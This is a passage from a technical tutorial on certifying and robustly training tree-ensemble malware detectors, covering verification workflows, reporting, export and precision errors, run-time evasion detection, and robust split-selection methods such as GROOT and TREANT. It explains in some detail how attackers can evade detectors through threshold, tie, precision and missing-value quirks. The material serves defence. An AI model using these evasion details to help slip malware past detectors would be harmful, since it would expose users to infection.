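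Veritas can compute both ends of the bracket itself. In the earlier version of the paper, a binary search over the radius used Veritas to check a digit classifier with 50 trees of depth 5 per digit. The search was run for 1,260 combinations of an image and a target digit, with a limit of ten seconds per check. In 99% of the searches, the evasions and proofs of safety that Veritas found determined the minimal distance exactly, because they left only one possible whole number of grey levels.

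## Verifying the deployed detector and reporting the result

Attacks, bounding verifiers and exact search each settle some of the files in a test set, and an analyst can combine them to settle most. The result describes the deployed detector only if the verifier uses the same trees, arithmetic and decision threshold. A sensible order of work is:

1. Fix the decision threshold at the intended false alarm rate, using benign files from outside the test set.
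2. Draw a random sample of malicious test files and keep the ones that the detector flags.
3. Export the trees to the verifier and check that the exported copy scores files as the deployed detector does.
4. Run a fast attack on each flagged file, and confirm every evasion on the deployed detector.
5. Run a bounding verifier on the files that survive.
6. Spend exact search, with a time limit per file, on whatever is left.

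Swapping steps 4 and 5 changes only the running time, since no file can have both a confirmed evasion and a valid certificate. The verifier should go first if the attack is slower. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the attack was slower than the multi-level verifier on all nine standard models. On HIGGS, the attack took 3.80 seconds per input and the verifier took 1.29.

### Why the decision threshold comes first

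The example detector flags files that score above 0. The nearest evasion of the example file moves *a* out of its middle band and *b* past 0.60, an L-infinity distance of 0.20. Suppose the operator raises the threshold to 0.2 to reduce false alarms. Moving *a* out of its band and *b* just past 0.45 lowers the score to 0.1, which is now enough to evade detection. The minimal distance falls from 0.20 to 0.05, even though the trees are the same and the unmodified file's score of 2.1 is still far above the threshold.

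A certified share means little without the false alarm rate that goes with it, and measuring that rate requires many benign files. At a rate of 0.1%, 10,000 benign files should produce about ten false alarms, and chance alone can easily move that count by three or more.

The analyst also has to pass the threshold to the verifier. Chen and colleagues' method tests whether the sum of the leaf values is above or below 0, but EMBER's baseline uses a decision threshold of about 1.91 on the raw sum. The analyst can correct for this by adding a one-leaf tree with the value −1.91. Without that correction, the verifier would certify a file whose raw sum an attacker can lower to 1, even though the deployed detector would let the edited file through.

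XGBoost can shift the decision threshold without the analyst noticing. According to the *Intercept* page of its documentation, versions since 2.0.0 estimate a starting value called base_score from the training data. For a logistic model, XGBoost adds the log-odds of base_score to the sum of the leaf values. A base_score of 0.5 adds 0, but 0.45 adds about −0.2. In the example detector, adding −0.2 has the same effect as raising the threshold to 0.2, so a verifier that sums only the leaf values would report a distance of 0.20 when the true distance is 0.05. Devos and colleagues include this constant in the sum that their verifier searches.

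Storing the lowest score that the verifier guarantees for each file, as well as the yes-or-no answer, helps show which certificates still hold when the decision threshold is raised. At a radius of 0.20, the example file's score cannot fall below 0.1, so its certificate holds for every threshold below 0.1. Lowering the threshold never invalidates a malicious file's certificate.

### A report on 1,000 malicious files

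Suppose the sample contains 1,000 malicious files and the detector flags 930 of them. With exact search limited to ten minutes per file, the remaining steps might go as follows.

| Step | Files checked | Certified | Evaded | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast attack | 930 | – | 235 | 695 |
| Bounding verifier | 695 | 560 | – | 135 |
| Exact search | 135 | 50 | 15 | 70 |
| Total | 930 | 610 | 250 | 70 |

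Certified detection, meaning certified accuracy on malicious files alone, is 61.0%. The 70 files still unresolved could raise this to 68.0% at most. Exact search takes at most 22.5 hours of computing here, but could take up to 155 hours if run on all 930 files with the same time limit per file.

Sampling adds a separate uncertainty. For a share of 61% in 1,000 independent files, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.61 × 0.39 / 1,000), or about 3 percentage points. Allowing for both sampling error and the unresolved files, the detector would flag roughly between 58% and 71% of all such malware despite the described attacker. More computing time narrows the gap left by the unresolved files, but reducing the sampling error requires more files. Halving that error takes 4,000 files, and probably more in practice, because malware samples from one family can be near-copies of each other.

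Researchers also divide by different totals. Chen and colleagues define verified accuracy as a share of all test samples. Devos and colleagues define adversarial robustness as a share of the correctly classified samples, which here gives 610/930, or 65.6%. That score can rise when a detector misses more malware. If this detector flagged only the 610 certified files, its adversarial robustness would be 100%, although it would miss 390 of the 1,000 malicious files. For a security product, the score should be a share of all the malicious files.

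A report that another analyst could check would contain at least these entries:

| Item | Entry in the hypothetical report |
|---|---|
| Detector | Checksum of the model file, with versions of the library and the feature extractor |
| Decision threshold | The raw score, the false alarm rate and the number of benign files behind it |
| Allowed set | Limits or prices for every feature, in original units |
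| Sample | 1,000 random malicious files from after the training period |
| Outcomes | 610 certified, 250 evaded, 70 unresolved, 70 missed |
| Certified detection | 61.0%, or at most 68.0%, with a sampling error of about 3 points |
| Tools | Names and versions, numerical tolerances, time limit per file |

### Errors in the exported trees

A correct verifier can still give wrong certificates if its copy of the trees differs from the deployed detector. For example, LightGBM and XGBoost treat a feature value equal to the split threshold differently. LightGBM sends it left, according to Microsoft's *tree.h* (2016), the source file that defines LightGBM's trees. XGBoost sends it right, because its split condition is "value < threshold", as stated in XGBoost's *Categorical Data*. A comment in *lgtree.go*, part of leaves, an independent library for running trained models, also notes the difference.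 Research papers differ too. Chen and colleagues' boxes send equal values left, although they trained their models with XGBoost, while Devos and colleagues use the strict comparison, which sends equal values right.

A single tie between a feature value and a split threshold can invalidate a certificate. The example file's certificate at an L-infinity radius of exactly 0.20 relies on *b* = 0.60 going left. If XGBoost ran the same trees, the point (0.55, 0.60) would go right in all three, score −0.6 and evade detection at a distance of exactly 0.20. Ties are most likely for whole-number features such as import counts. An exporter can avoid the problem by replacing each XGBoost split threshold with the next lower 32-bit number, so that testing "at or below" the new threshold gives the same result as testing "below" the old one.

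That remedy works because XGBoost stores its data as 32-bit numbers, but this can also make a 64-bit copy of a model give different results. In *XGBoost from JSON*, Stevenson trained a one-split model on dates written as whole numbers, such as 20180131. Stored in 32 bits, that date becomes 20180132, which was also the split threshold. XGBoost therefore sent it to the right branch, while a 64-bit copy sent it to the left. When Stevenson compared the scores to two decimal places, only the rows with that date disagreed. At full precision, every row disagreed until Stevenson also converted the leaf values and the arithmetic to 32 bits.

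Some malware detectors use a file's compilation timestamp as a feature. Measured in seconds since 1970, it is now well over a billion, and 32-bit floating-point numbers in that range are 128 apart. An attacker who changes the timestamp by one second may leave the detector's input unchanged or move it by 128.

Documentation can be wrong about the precision of split thresholds. *Float precision at split boundaries*, a guide for tidypredict, a tool that turns models into database queries, lists LightGBM among the libraries with 32-bit thresholds, but LightGBM's source code stores them as 64-bit numbers.

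Numerical precision can also change the verdict even when every tree takes the right branch. In the example detector, a file with *a* = 0.44 and *b* = 0.40 scores −1.0 + 0.8 + 0.5. This sum is slightly above 0.3 in 64-bit arithmetic, but exactly equals the stored value of 0.3 in 32-bit arithmetic. If the detector flags scores above 0.3, it will flag this file only when it uses 64-bit arithmetic.

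According to LightGBM's *Advanced Topics*, LightGBM treats NaN ("not a number") as missing by default, and the *zero_as_missing* option makes it treat zeros the same way. Nodes that handle missing values send them down a default branch, whatever the split threshold. Other nodes treat NaN as 0. XGBoost also stores a default direction in each node, and the user can choose which value means "missing", according to XGBoost's *Python API Reference*.

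With *zero_as_missing*, a leaf may no longer have a single interval for each feature. Suppose both nodes of the example's tree 3 sent zeros right by default. A file with no imports would then get −0.4 instead of +0.5. If an attacker can set *a* freely and *b* anywhere from 0 to 0.60, a verifier that ignored this rule would find a lowest score of 0.1 and certify the example file. The deployed detector would score (0.40, 0) at −0.6 and classify it as benign. The problem could affect many of EMBER's hashed import features, each of which is zero when a file imports nothing that hashes to its slot. If an attacker can make a feature missing, for example by damaging a header so that the parser fails, the allowed set must also include the missing value.

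Even code exported by the library itself can handle these branches incorrectly. wuciting (2025), in *[cpp] fix*, a proposed correction to LightGBM, reported that LightGBM's generated C++ code skipped the comparison with the split threshold at nodes with missing-value handling, so valid feature values could take the wrong branch. The C++ predictions did not match the Python ones.

Instead of comparing a value with a threshold, a categorical split in LightGBM sends a listed set of categories left and all others right, so the left branch might hold categories 2, 5 and 9. Microsoft's source code stores these sets in a separate list and uses the node's threshold field for the set's position in that list. An exporter that does not check the node's type will read this position as a split threshold and produce a plausible but meaningless tree. XGBoost's categorical splits test either for membership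 of a set or for equality with one category. A verifier that handles only intervals needs each categorical feature converted to a one-hot group.

### Errors in the search and the summary

Integer-programming solvers allow tiny constraint violations, so a split variable of 0.999999 may count as 1. The guard value of 0.0001 that Kantchelian and colleagues used makes the reported distance slightly too large, so the analyst should subtract it before calling the result a certified radius. Scores need a similar margin. If the program searches for scores up to slightly above the decision threshold, small numerical errors can prevent a certificate from being issued but are less likely to create a false one.

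A script that records only whether the verifier found an evasion can easily count timeouts as robust. In *Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani call the verifier VoTE's three outcomes for a region pass, fail and unsure. A file whose verification times out still has unsure regions, and their formula for robustness over a test set counts only inputs proven robust. Treating the 70 unresolved files in the hypothetical report as robust would raise the reported robustness from 61.0% to 68.0%.

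An average distance does not show how many files are fragile. If half of a detector's files have a minimal distance of 0.01 and half have 0.19, the average is 0.10, but an attacker with a budget of 0.05 can evade detection with half of them. Chen and colleagues reported an average guaranteed radius of 0.253 for an ensemble of 200 robustly trained trees that recognises handwritten digits, yet they could verify only 78% of test images at a radius of 0.2. Reporting the certified share of files at several budgets, as a curve or a table, avoids this problem.

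Retraining moves split thresholds and changes leaf values, so old certificates do not carry over to a new model. But if the vendor keeps the old trees and only adds new ones, the old guaranteed score plus the lowest leaf value of each new tree is a valid lower bound on the new score. For example, adding a tree whose lowest leaf is −0.05 would reduce the example file's guaranteed score at a radius of 0.20 from 0.1 to 0.05, and the certificate would still hold. LightGBM's source includes a function that returns a tree's lowest leaf value. After many updates the bound becomes too loose, and the analyst has to run the verifier again.

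Most of these errors leave a recognisable trace:

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Wrong branch at ties | Scores agree on ordinary files but differ on inputs that equal a split threshold |
| Mixed precision | Scores differ in the last digits on most files, and by much more on a few |
| Missing intercept | Scores differ by the same amount on every file |
| Wrong missing-value branch | Differences are confined to files with missing values, or appear only in the exported code |
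| Categorical split read as numeric | Differences come only from trees that use a categorical feature |
| Solver tolerance | A reported evasion fails on the deployed detector, or a confirmed evasion lies inside a certified radius |
| Timeouts counted as robust | The robust share rises when the analyst shortens the time limit |
| Misleading average | The lowest tenth of distances is far below the average |
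| Outdated certificates | The deployed model's checksum differs from the one in the report |

Comparing the leaf that each tree reaches, as well as the total score, quickly identifies the faulty tree.

### Checking each file as it arrives

A certified share describes a test set, so an operator cannot use it to decide whether a newly arrived file is an evasion. In principle, a verifier can check a file that the detector passed by searching backwards from it, with the limits on increases and decreases swapped. If no vector that the attacker could have started from scores above the decision threshold, the file cannot be an evasion by that attacker. In the example detector, a file at (0.44, 0.61) scores −0.6, but one at (0.46, 0.61) scores 1.2, so the first file warrants further inspection under any budget above 0.02. The check would also flag a benign file at the same point, and the search has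 to run again for every file.

Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani's Iceman moves the search offline. It protects intrusion detection systems that use tree ensembles to spot attacks in network traffic. VoTE normally stops at the first region that breaks the robustness property, but Iceman's modified version continues until it has found all such regions around the correctly classified training and validation samples. Iceman stores these regions as a set of intervals for each feature.

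When a new sample arrives, Iceman checks whether each feature's value lies in the stored intervals. It combines the results into an L0 distance weighted by how much the ensemble relies on each feature. If the distance is below a tuned cut-off, Iceman marks the sample as a likely evasion. It then combines this result with the ensemble's verdict to produce four kinds of alert, so that likely evasions go to the top of an analyst's queue and likely false alarms go lower down.

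Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani tested Iceman on two sets of network traffic and two sets of messages from inside cars, using ensembles of 25 or 50 trees. Finding the regions took between 33 and 155 minutes. On equal numbers of ordinary samples and simulated evasions, Iceman's accuracy was between 98% and 100%, while that of a rival method, OC-Score, was between 50% and 98%. OC-Score compares the leaves that a sample reaches with those that correctly classified training samples reached, and looks for an unusual combination. Iceman was 5 to 115 times faster because it compares each sample with one set of intervals instead of a long list of earlier samples.

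Iceman can warn that a sample may be an evasion, but its output is not proof either way. VoTE guarantees that every point in a region it marks as failed gets the wrong label, but Iceman stores the intervals separately for each feature, without recording which ones belong to the same region. A harmless sample can therefore match on every feature without lying in any of the regions, and an evasion that starts from an unfamiliar attack may not match. The experiments simulated evasions with VoTE itself and Veritas, changing each feature by at most 0.5% of its range. They did not test an attacker who knows about Iceman and could look for evasions outside the stored intervals.

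Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani later measured absolute prediction times for a different design, Maverick, in *Real-Time Evasion Detection in Tree Ensemble Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems*. Maverick uses a neural network trained to reproduce the lists of leaves that normal samples reach, and a large reconstruction error marks a likely evasion. On two ensembles of 254 trees, Maverick averaged 74 and 56 microseconds per prediction, while OC-Score took about 6,300 and 31,500. Only Maverick was fast enough for a car's network, where messages can arrive every 112 microseconds.

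A file scanner has more time. Even 31,500 microseconds is about a thirtieth of a second, which might be acceptable alongside a static model that takes fractions of a second per file. However, OC-Score's search gets slower as its reference set grows, and EMBER has 600,000 labelled training files. Run-time checks also need updating whenever the ensemble changes. Maverick's neural network, which took 21 to 199 minutes to build, needs retraining, and Iceman needs a new set of regions.

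## Choosing tree splits that hold under attack

If most malicious files have an evasion close by, even a perfect verifier can certify only a few of them. Robust training tries to grow trees with fewer close evasions. Its simplest form changes only the score used to choose each node's split in ordinary training.

### How an ordinary trainer scores a split

The training algorithm starts with all the training files at the root. For each feature, it sorts the files by value, tries a threshold between each pair of neighbouring values, and scores how well the threshold separates malware from benign files. It keeps the feature and threshold that score best, sends the files left or right, and repeats the search on each side until it reaches a limit such as a maximum depth. The procedure is greedy because it never changes an earlier split.

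A common score for single trees and random forests is Gini impurity. For a group of N₀ benign and N₁ malicious files, it is

G = 1 − (N₀ / (N₀ + N₁))² − (N₁ / (N₀ + N₁))².

The impurity is 0 if all the files belong to one class and 0.5 if the classes are equally common. A split's score is the average impurity of its two sides, weighted by the number of files on each, and a lower score is better.

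Suppose eight training files have these values on one feature:

- benign: 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.48
- malicious: 0.52, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90

A threshold of 0.50 separates the classes perfectly, so its impurity is 0 and its accuracy is 100%. A threshold of 0.39 puts the benign file at 0.48 among the malware, which raises the right side's impurity to 0.32 and the weighted average to 0.20, and lowers accuracy to 87.5%. An ordinary trainer picks 0.50 because its impurity is lower.

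XGBoost instead scores a split by how much it reduces the training loss. Each file contributes two numbers, the slope of its loss with respect to its current score and the curvature of that loss. Let g_L and g_R be the sums of the slopes on the left and right, and h_L and h_R the sums of the curvatures. Then

gain = ½ [ g_L² / (h_L + λ) + g_R² / (h_R + λ) − (g_L + g_R)² / (h_L + h_R + λ) ] − γ.

The constant λ keeps leaf values small, and γ is a fixed penalty for adding a leaf. The gain is large when most slopes within each side of the split have the same sign, because one leaf value can then improve the predictions for most files on that side. If every file starts with a predicted probability of 0.5, the slope is +0.5 for benign files and −0.5 for malicious files, and the curvature is 0.25 for all files. With λ = 1 and γ = 0, the gain is 2.00 for a split at 0.50 and 1.14 for a split at 0.39,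 so XGBoost also picks 0.50.

### Scoring the worst case

Now suppose an attacker can shift any value by up to 0.05. With a threshold of 0.50, the benign file at 0.48 can rise to 0.53 and the malicious one at 0.52 can fall to 0.47. Both are then misclassified, and accuracy drops to 75%. With a threshold of 0.39, no file is close enough to cross, so accuracy stays at 87.5%.

A robust trainer takes this into account when it scores each threshold. If the attacker can lower a feature by at most l and raise it by at most h, the files that can cross a threshold η are those on the left within h of it and those on the right within l of it. These files are movable, and all the others are fixed. The robust score is the worst score that any assignment of the movable files to the two sides can produce. At 0.50, the example has two movable files and four assignments:

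| Benign file at 0.48 | Malicious file at 0.52 | Gini impurity | XGBoost gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Right | 0 | 2.00 |
| Left | Left | 0.20 | 1.14 |
| Right | Right | 0.20 | 1.14 |
| Right | Left | 0.375 | 0.50 |

In the worst case, a split at 0.50 has an impurity of 0.375 and a gain of 0.50. A split at 0.39 still has an impurity of 0.20 and a gain of 1.14, so robust training selects 0.39 under either measure.

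The best split depends on who attacks and in which direction. Vos and Verwer (2020) point out in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* that a sender of ordinary email has no wish to be mistaken for a spammer. If only malware authors change their files, and they can only raise this feature, the file at 0.52 can only move away from the threshold. No file can then cross 0.50, so splitting there is again 100% accurate with or without an attack. Training against a needlessly strong attacker would have produced a split that misclassifies one file in eight.

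With m movable files there are 2ᵐ assignments, which is more than a billion for 30 files. The trainer needs the worst one for every threshold of every feature at every node. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, express the search as an integer program with one yes-or-no variable per movable file, a type of problem that is NP-hard in general. (The lead author is Hongge Chen, who also led the work on multi-level verification. Yizheng Chen led the work on cost-aware training.)

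With Gini impurity, the search doesn't have to try every possible assignment of files, because the impurity depends only on how many files of each class are on each side of the split. It doesn't matter which malicious files move, only how many. XGBoost's formula uses the slope and curvature of the loss for each file, so the choice of files does matter once the first trees have given them different scores.

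### Finding the worst assignment

For boosted trees, Hongge Chen and colleagues check only four representative cases: no files move, all movable files go left, all movable files go right, and all movable files swap sides. The trainer takes the worst of the four scores. This takes a fixed amount of work per threshold and requires only a small change to XGBoost's split-finding code.

In the example, the swap is the true worst case. But if the malicious file were at 0.49 instead of 0.52, both movable files would start to the left of 0.50. Each of the four cases would then keep them together, for an impurity of 0.20. The worst assignment puts the benign file on the right and the malicious one on the left, for an impurity of 0.375. Checking only the four cases can therefore make a split look more robust than it is. Calzavara and colleagues criticise the method for this in *TREANT*, because an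 attacker can choose an assignment that the trainer never checked.

Yizheng Chen and colleagues use an algorithm that starts with only the fixed files in place and assigns the movable files one at a time. It tries each movable file on both sides and leaves it on the side that gives the worse score. In the example, the fixed files are three benign ones on the left and three malicious ones on the right. Adding the movable benign file on the left would keep the impurity at 0, while adding it on the right raises the impurity to 0.21, so the file goes right. The movable malicious file then goes left, which gives the true worst case of 0.375. The result is the same if both movable files start on the left, because the algorithm ignores their starting positions.

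This algorithm works with any score, including Gini impurity and XGBoost's gain, and needs two score calculations per movable file. It can miss the worst assignment because it never moves a file after placing it. Yizheng Chen and colleagues compared it with the four cases on every split they evaluated while training on four datasets. It found a more damaging assignment in 88% to 99.7% of splits and a less damaging one in 0% to 8.6%. The greedy assignment is exact when the score is Gini impurity and only malware can move. Each extra malicious file on a side then adds less impurity than the one before, so taking the largest available increase each time gives the largest total.

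GROOT, the method that Vos and Verwer propose, replaces the search with a formula. A split is least useful when it puts the same fraction of the benign files and of the malicious files on the left, because knowing the side then says nothing about the class. Let L₀ and L₁ be the numbers of fixed benign and malicious files on the left, R₀ and R₁ the numbers on the right, and I₀ and I₁ the numbers of movable files. If the attacker places y benign and x malicious movable files on the left, the worst case satisfies

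(L₀ + y) / (L₀ + R₀ + I₀) = (L₁ + x) / (L₁ + R₁ + I₁).

Vos and Verwer prove that the weighted impurity is a concave function of x and y, so any point on this line is a maximum. If only malware moves, the formula becomes

x = (L₀(R₁ + I₁) − L₁R₀) / (L₀ + R₀).

Suppose a threshold puts 80 benign files on the left and 20 on the right. Of 100 malicious files, 20 are fixed on the left, 10 are fixed on the right, and 70 are on the right but movable. Without an attack, the impurity is 0.32. The formula gives x = (80 × 80 − 20 × 20) / 100 = 60. With 60 of the movable files on the left, each side is half malicious, so the impurity is 0.5 and the split no longer helps separate the classes. Moving all 70 would raise the impurity slightly less, because the right side would then be mostly benign.

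The formula can give a fraction or a number larger than the number of files that can move, so GROOT rounds the result and limits it to the possible range. If only malware moves, checking the whole numbers on either side of x still gives the exact worst case. If both classes move, this result can be slightly less harmful than the worst case.

GROOT also tries more thresholds than an ordinary trainer. For a file at 0.48 and a shift of 0.05, it tests 0.43, 0.48 and 0.53, because at these points the file becomes movable, changes sides or stops being movable. In the example, 0.53 is as good under attack as 0.39. Another setting, ρ, covers cases where only some malware authors adapt their files. At ρ = 0.2, GROOT treats only a fifth of the files within reach as movable. This improves accuracy on unmodified files, but the score no longer measures the worst case.

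Calzavara and colleagues choose the leaf values and the worst assignment together in TREANT. For each threshold, TREANT divides the files into those that always go left, those that always go right, and those that could do either. It then looks for the two leaf values that minimise

the loss of the left files + the loss of the right files + the larger of the two possible losses for each movable file.

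If the loss is convex, so is this sum, and a standard numerical solver can minimise it without listing any assignments. With squared error, the targets in the example are 0 for benign files and 1 for malicious ones. At a threshold of 0.50, ordinary training gives leaf values of 0 and 1, and the two movable files have a loss of 1 each, for a total of 2. TREANT sets the leaf values to 0.25 and 0.75, which lowers the total to 1.5. At a threshold of 0.39, the best leaf values are 0 and 0.8, and the total is 0.8, so TREANT also selects 0.39.

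| Method | Scores it can use | Work per threshold | Guarantee for a single split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four cases | Any | Four score calculations | None |
| Greedy assignment | Any | Two score calculations per movable file | None in general, but exact for Gini impurity if one class moves |
| GROOT | Gini impurity | One formula | Worst case, apart from rounding and range limits |
| TREANT | Any convex loss | A numerical optimisation | Best leaf values for the worst case, up to the solver's precision |

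GROOT's running time grows as n log n for n training files, the same as for ordinary trees. TREANT's grows as n² and can double with each additional attack rule. All the guarantees in the table apply only to training files, so checking robustness on a new file still requires a verifier.

### What growing one split at a time misses

A split that is safe when the trainer adds it can become unsafe later, because the attacker sees the finished tree. Calzavara and colleagues illustrate this with seven training points whose targets are −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2. The attacker can move the point with target 0 to either side of the root's threshold by shifting one feature.

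With leaf values of −1 and 2, the squared error is 2 without an attack and 5 with one. TREANT's robust leaf values, −1.5 and 1.6, reduce the error under attack to 3.7. With these values, the attacker does best by sending the movable point to the right leaf, where its error is 2.56, compared with 2.25 in the left leaf.

Next, suppose the trainer splits the right leaf on a feature that the attacker can't change, with new leaf values of 1 and 2. The movable point would land in the leaf with value 1. If the attacker still sent the point right, the total error would fall to 2.5. But the attacker can now cause a larger error by leaving the point on the left, where its error is 2.25 instead of 1. The total error under attack is then 3.75, which is higher than before the split.

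TREANT prevents this with a property called attack invariance, which means that no new split may give the attacker a reason to change route. The four-case method has no such safeguard. When TREANT sends a movable file right, it requires all later splits to keep the file's loss at or above a set level on the right and at or below that level on the left. In the example, the constraint raises the new leaf's value from 1 to 1.5, and the error under attack falls to 3.0. Every movable file adds more constraints, which rule out some otherwise good trees.

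Greedy growth can also miss splits that are useful only in combination. Suppose malware has either high entropy or many imports but never both, while benign files have both or neither. If all four combinations are equally common, splitting on either feature alone leaves both sides half malicious, so neither split improves the score. Yet a tree that splits on one feature and then the other classifies every file correctly. Robust scoring doesn't help because it still evaluates one split at a time.

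In boosting, a shift that moves a file across a threshold in the new tree may also lower its score in earlier trees. The four-case and greedy methods don't count that drop, because the slopes and curvatures in XGBoost's gain formula come from each file's score before any attack. In its experiments, *TREANT* combines individually robust trees into a random forest instead of boosting them.

### Optimal trees and relabelled leaves

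For a single small tree, a solver can choose all the splits at once. *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2021) introduces ROCT, which finds the tree with the fewest training errors under attack. Robust training normally has two nested problems, because the trainer minimises errors while the attacker maximises them. For a tree that outputs a class, the attacker's problem reduces to checking whether a file can reach any leaf with the wrong label. If it can, the file counts as an error.

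ROCT writes this check into an integer program or a logic formula. Some variables set each node's feature and threshold, and others set each leaf's label. For each file and node, two more variables record whether the file can go left and whether it can go right, and both can be true. The solver minimises the number of files that can reach a leaf with the wrong label. It can start from a tree grown by GROOT, which gives it a good solution to improve on.

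Given enough time, ROCT proves that its tree is the best possible for the chosen depth. In Vos and Verwer's experiments, it did so for trees of depth two on six of eight datasets. The greedy methods scored nearly as well, so the weaknesses of greedy growth may matter little in practice. However, the experiments used shallow single trees on fairly small datasets, and the result may not hold for an ensemble of 100 trees with thousands of features.

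Vos and Verwer also calculate the highest accuracy under attack that any type of model could reach on a dataset. If a benign file and a malicious file can both move to the same point, no classifier can label both correctly there. The method forms as many of these pairs as possible, using each file at most once, and any model must misclassify at least one file in each pair under attack. In the one-feature example, the files at 0.48 and 0.52 form the only pair, so no model can classify more than seven of the eight files correctly under shifts of 0.05. The threshold of 0.39 reaches this limit of 87.5%, so a more complex tree couldn't improve on it.

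Demirören (2025), in *The Search for Optimal Robust Classification Trees*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, replaces the general-purpose solver with a specialised search called RobTree. For trees of depth two, it was up to 100 times faster than ROCT. Much of the saving comes from proofs that the search can skip certain thresholds:

- Only the upper end of each file's range needs testing as a threshold. For the file at 0.48, that is 0.53. This halves the number of candidates compared with ROCT.
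- Moving up from one candidate to the next can remove at most one error. If the best tree with a given threshold has five more errors than the best tree found so far, the next five candidates can't beat that tree either.
- For a range of possible root thresholds, the search can ignore the files in the range and find the best subtrees for the files on either side. The errors of these subtrees give a lower bound for every threshold in the range.

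Without attackers, a search for the optimal tree can often save time by solving the left and right subtrees separately. With attackers, the subtrees are no longer independent, because an attacker may be able to move a file into either one, and the file counts as an error if either subtree misclassifies it. RobTree still handles only trees of depth two, though Demirören describes how to extend it.

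Relabeling an existing tree's leaves is a much smaller problem. An ordinary trainer gives each leaf the majority class of the files that land there, ignoring files that an attacker could move there. Suppose a tree splits the example's feature at 0.39 and 0.50. The middle leaf contains only the benign file at 0.48, so it is labeled benign, and the tree is 100% accurate. Under shifts of 0.05, the benign file at 0.48 can reach the malicious leaf on the right, and the malicious file at 0.52 can reach the benign leaf in the middle. Both count as errors, so accuracy under attack falls to 75%.

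Relabelling the middle leaf as malicious raises accuracy under attack to 87.5%, because every leaf that the file at 0.52 can reach now has the right label, but it causes one error on unmodified files. Demirören cites an algorithm by Vos and colleagues that chooses such labels for a given tree and can improve trees grown by greedy methods. Relabelling doesn't change the splits, so it can follow any of the training methods above.

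### Results on general benchmarks

Hongge Chen and colleagues tested the four-case method on boosted trees for 11 datasets. On handwritten 2s and 6s, the average minimal L-infinity distance rose from 0.064 to 0.315, while accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 99.7%. Accuracy stayed the same or improved on four other datasets and fell on the remaining six. On cod-rna, a genetics dataset, the distance rose from 0.034 to 0.054, but accuracy fell from 96.5% to 88.0%. On the particle physics dataset HIGGS, accuracy fell from 76.0% to 70.9%. Some of the robust models also needed deeper trees to come close to the accuracy of ordinary models.

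Yizheng Chen and colleagues compared their greedy assignment with this method and with regular training on four of the same datasets, replacing their cost model with a plain L-infinity radius. They used an integer program to measure the exact minimal distances on 5,000 test inputs for cod-rna and about 100 for each of the other datasets. Each table cell lists the results for regular training, the 2019 four-case method and the greedy assignment, in that order.

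| Dataset | Average minimal distance | Accuracy | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.219 / 0.329 / 0.441 | 97.8% / 96.4% / 99.3% | 1.0% / 1.0% / 1.0% |
| cod-rna | 0.034 / 0.056 / 0.066 | 96.5% / 88.1% / 89.6% | 2.6% / 4.4% / 7.4% |
| ijcnn1 | 0.027 / 0.033 / 0.046 | 97.9% / 96.0% / 93.7% | 1.6% / 2.2% / 1.6% |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 0.061 / 0.313 / 0.332 | 99.3% / 99.3% / 98.6% | 0.6% / 0.7% / 1.7% |

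On average, the greedy assignment increased the minimal distance to 2.78 times that of regular boosted trees and 1.25 times that of the 2019 method. The 2.78 average is high largely because of the digits dataset, where the factor was 5.45. On the other three datasets, it was between 1.7 and 2.0.

Part of the advantage over the 2019 method may come from tuning. Yizheng Chen and colleagues searched for a good training radius for their own method but kept the 2019 paper's radii for the earlier one. On cod-rna, they used a radius of 0.035 for their method and 0.20 for the 2019 method, and training against an attacker as strong as 0.20 can ruin many useful splits.

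The false-positive rates would be a serious problem for a malware detector. The rate nearly tripled on cod-rna and the digits, and even the regular models' rates were well above the 0.1% at which EMBER's baseline operates. All the models used a cut-off of 0.5, and the improvements might differ at the higher cut-off needed for a low false-positive rate.

For random forests, both robust methods used the same training radii. The greedy assignment increased the distance to 3.52 times that of regular forests. The paper reports a 1.7-times improvement over the four-case method, but its figures for the individual datasets average about 1.5. The largest of these, 2.07 on ijcnn1, comes from a model that hardly ever predicts the rarer class, which would make a malware detector very stable under attack but of little use. The model's accuracy is 92%, compared with 90.5% for always predicting the common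 class, and its area under the ROC curve is only 0.75.

The four-case method did much worse in Calzavara and colleagues' experiments, where attackers followed rules within a budget. The figures below are areas under the ROC curve at the largest budget, and a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Adversarial boosting is an older method that adds evasions to the training data.

| Dataset | Adversarial boosting | Four cases | TREANT forest |
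|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.793 | 0.528 | 0.887 |
| Wine quality | 0.732 | 0.544 | 0.801 |
| Credit card default | 0.622 | 0.613 | 0.744 |

At the smallest budget, all three methods performed similarly on the census data, with areas between 0.88 and 0.90. TREANT's advantage therefore appeared mainly against strong attackers, under rules that its developers wrote.

With a plain L-infinity attacker, the differences were smaller. Vos and Verwer trained single trees of depth four on 14 datasets and let the attacker shift every feature by up to 0.1. GROOT and TREANT both raised average accuracy under attack by about 21 percentage points over ordinary trees, and the four-case method was about 2 points behind them. On Spambase, which contains 4,601 emails, accuracy under attack was 34.0% for the ordinary tree, 83.7% for TREANT, 84.3% for the four-case method and 87.4% for GROOT. Robust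 training made no difference on two datasets, because the ordinary trees' splits already had few samples close enough for the attacker to move across. GROOT was about 100 times faster than TREANT on average. The 2021 version of GROOT also trains random forests, in seconds to minutes.

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) compared methods that were each tuned for both ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. The table shows median accuracy before and after an L-infinity attack on three of the paper's six datasets. The Microsoft dataset is for predicting which computers will become infected, so it doesn't test detection of malicious files.

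| Method | Payment fraud | Microsoft malware prediction | Ionosphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular forest | 77% → 10% | 58% → 41% | 92% → 83% |
| Regular boosted trees | 76% → 3% | 56% → 45% | 85% → 80% |
| GROOT forest | 77% → 76% | 59% → 58% | 94% → 92% |
| Four-case forest | 76% → 73% | 60% → 57% | 94% → 88% |
| Four-case boosted trees | 74% → 41% | 59% → 46% | 91% → 80% |

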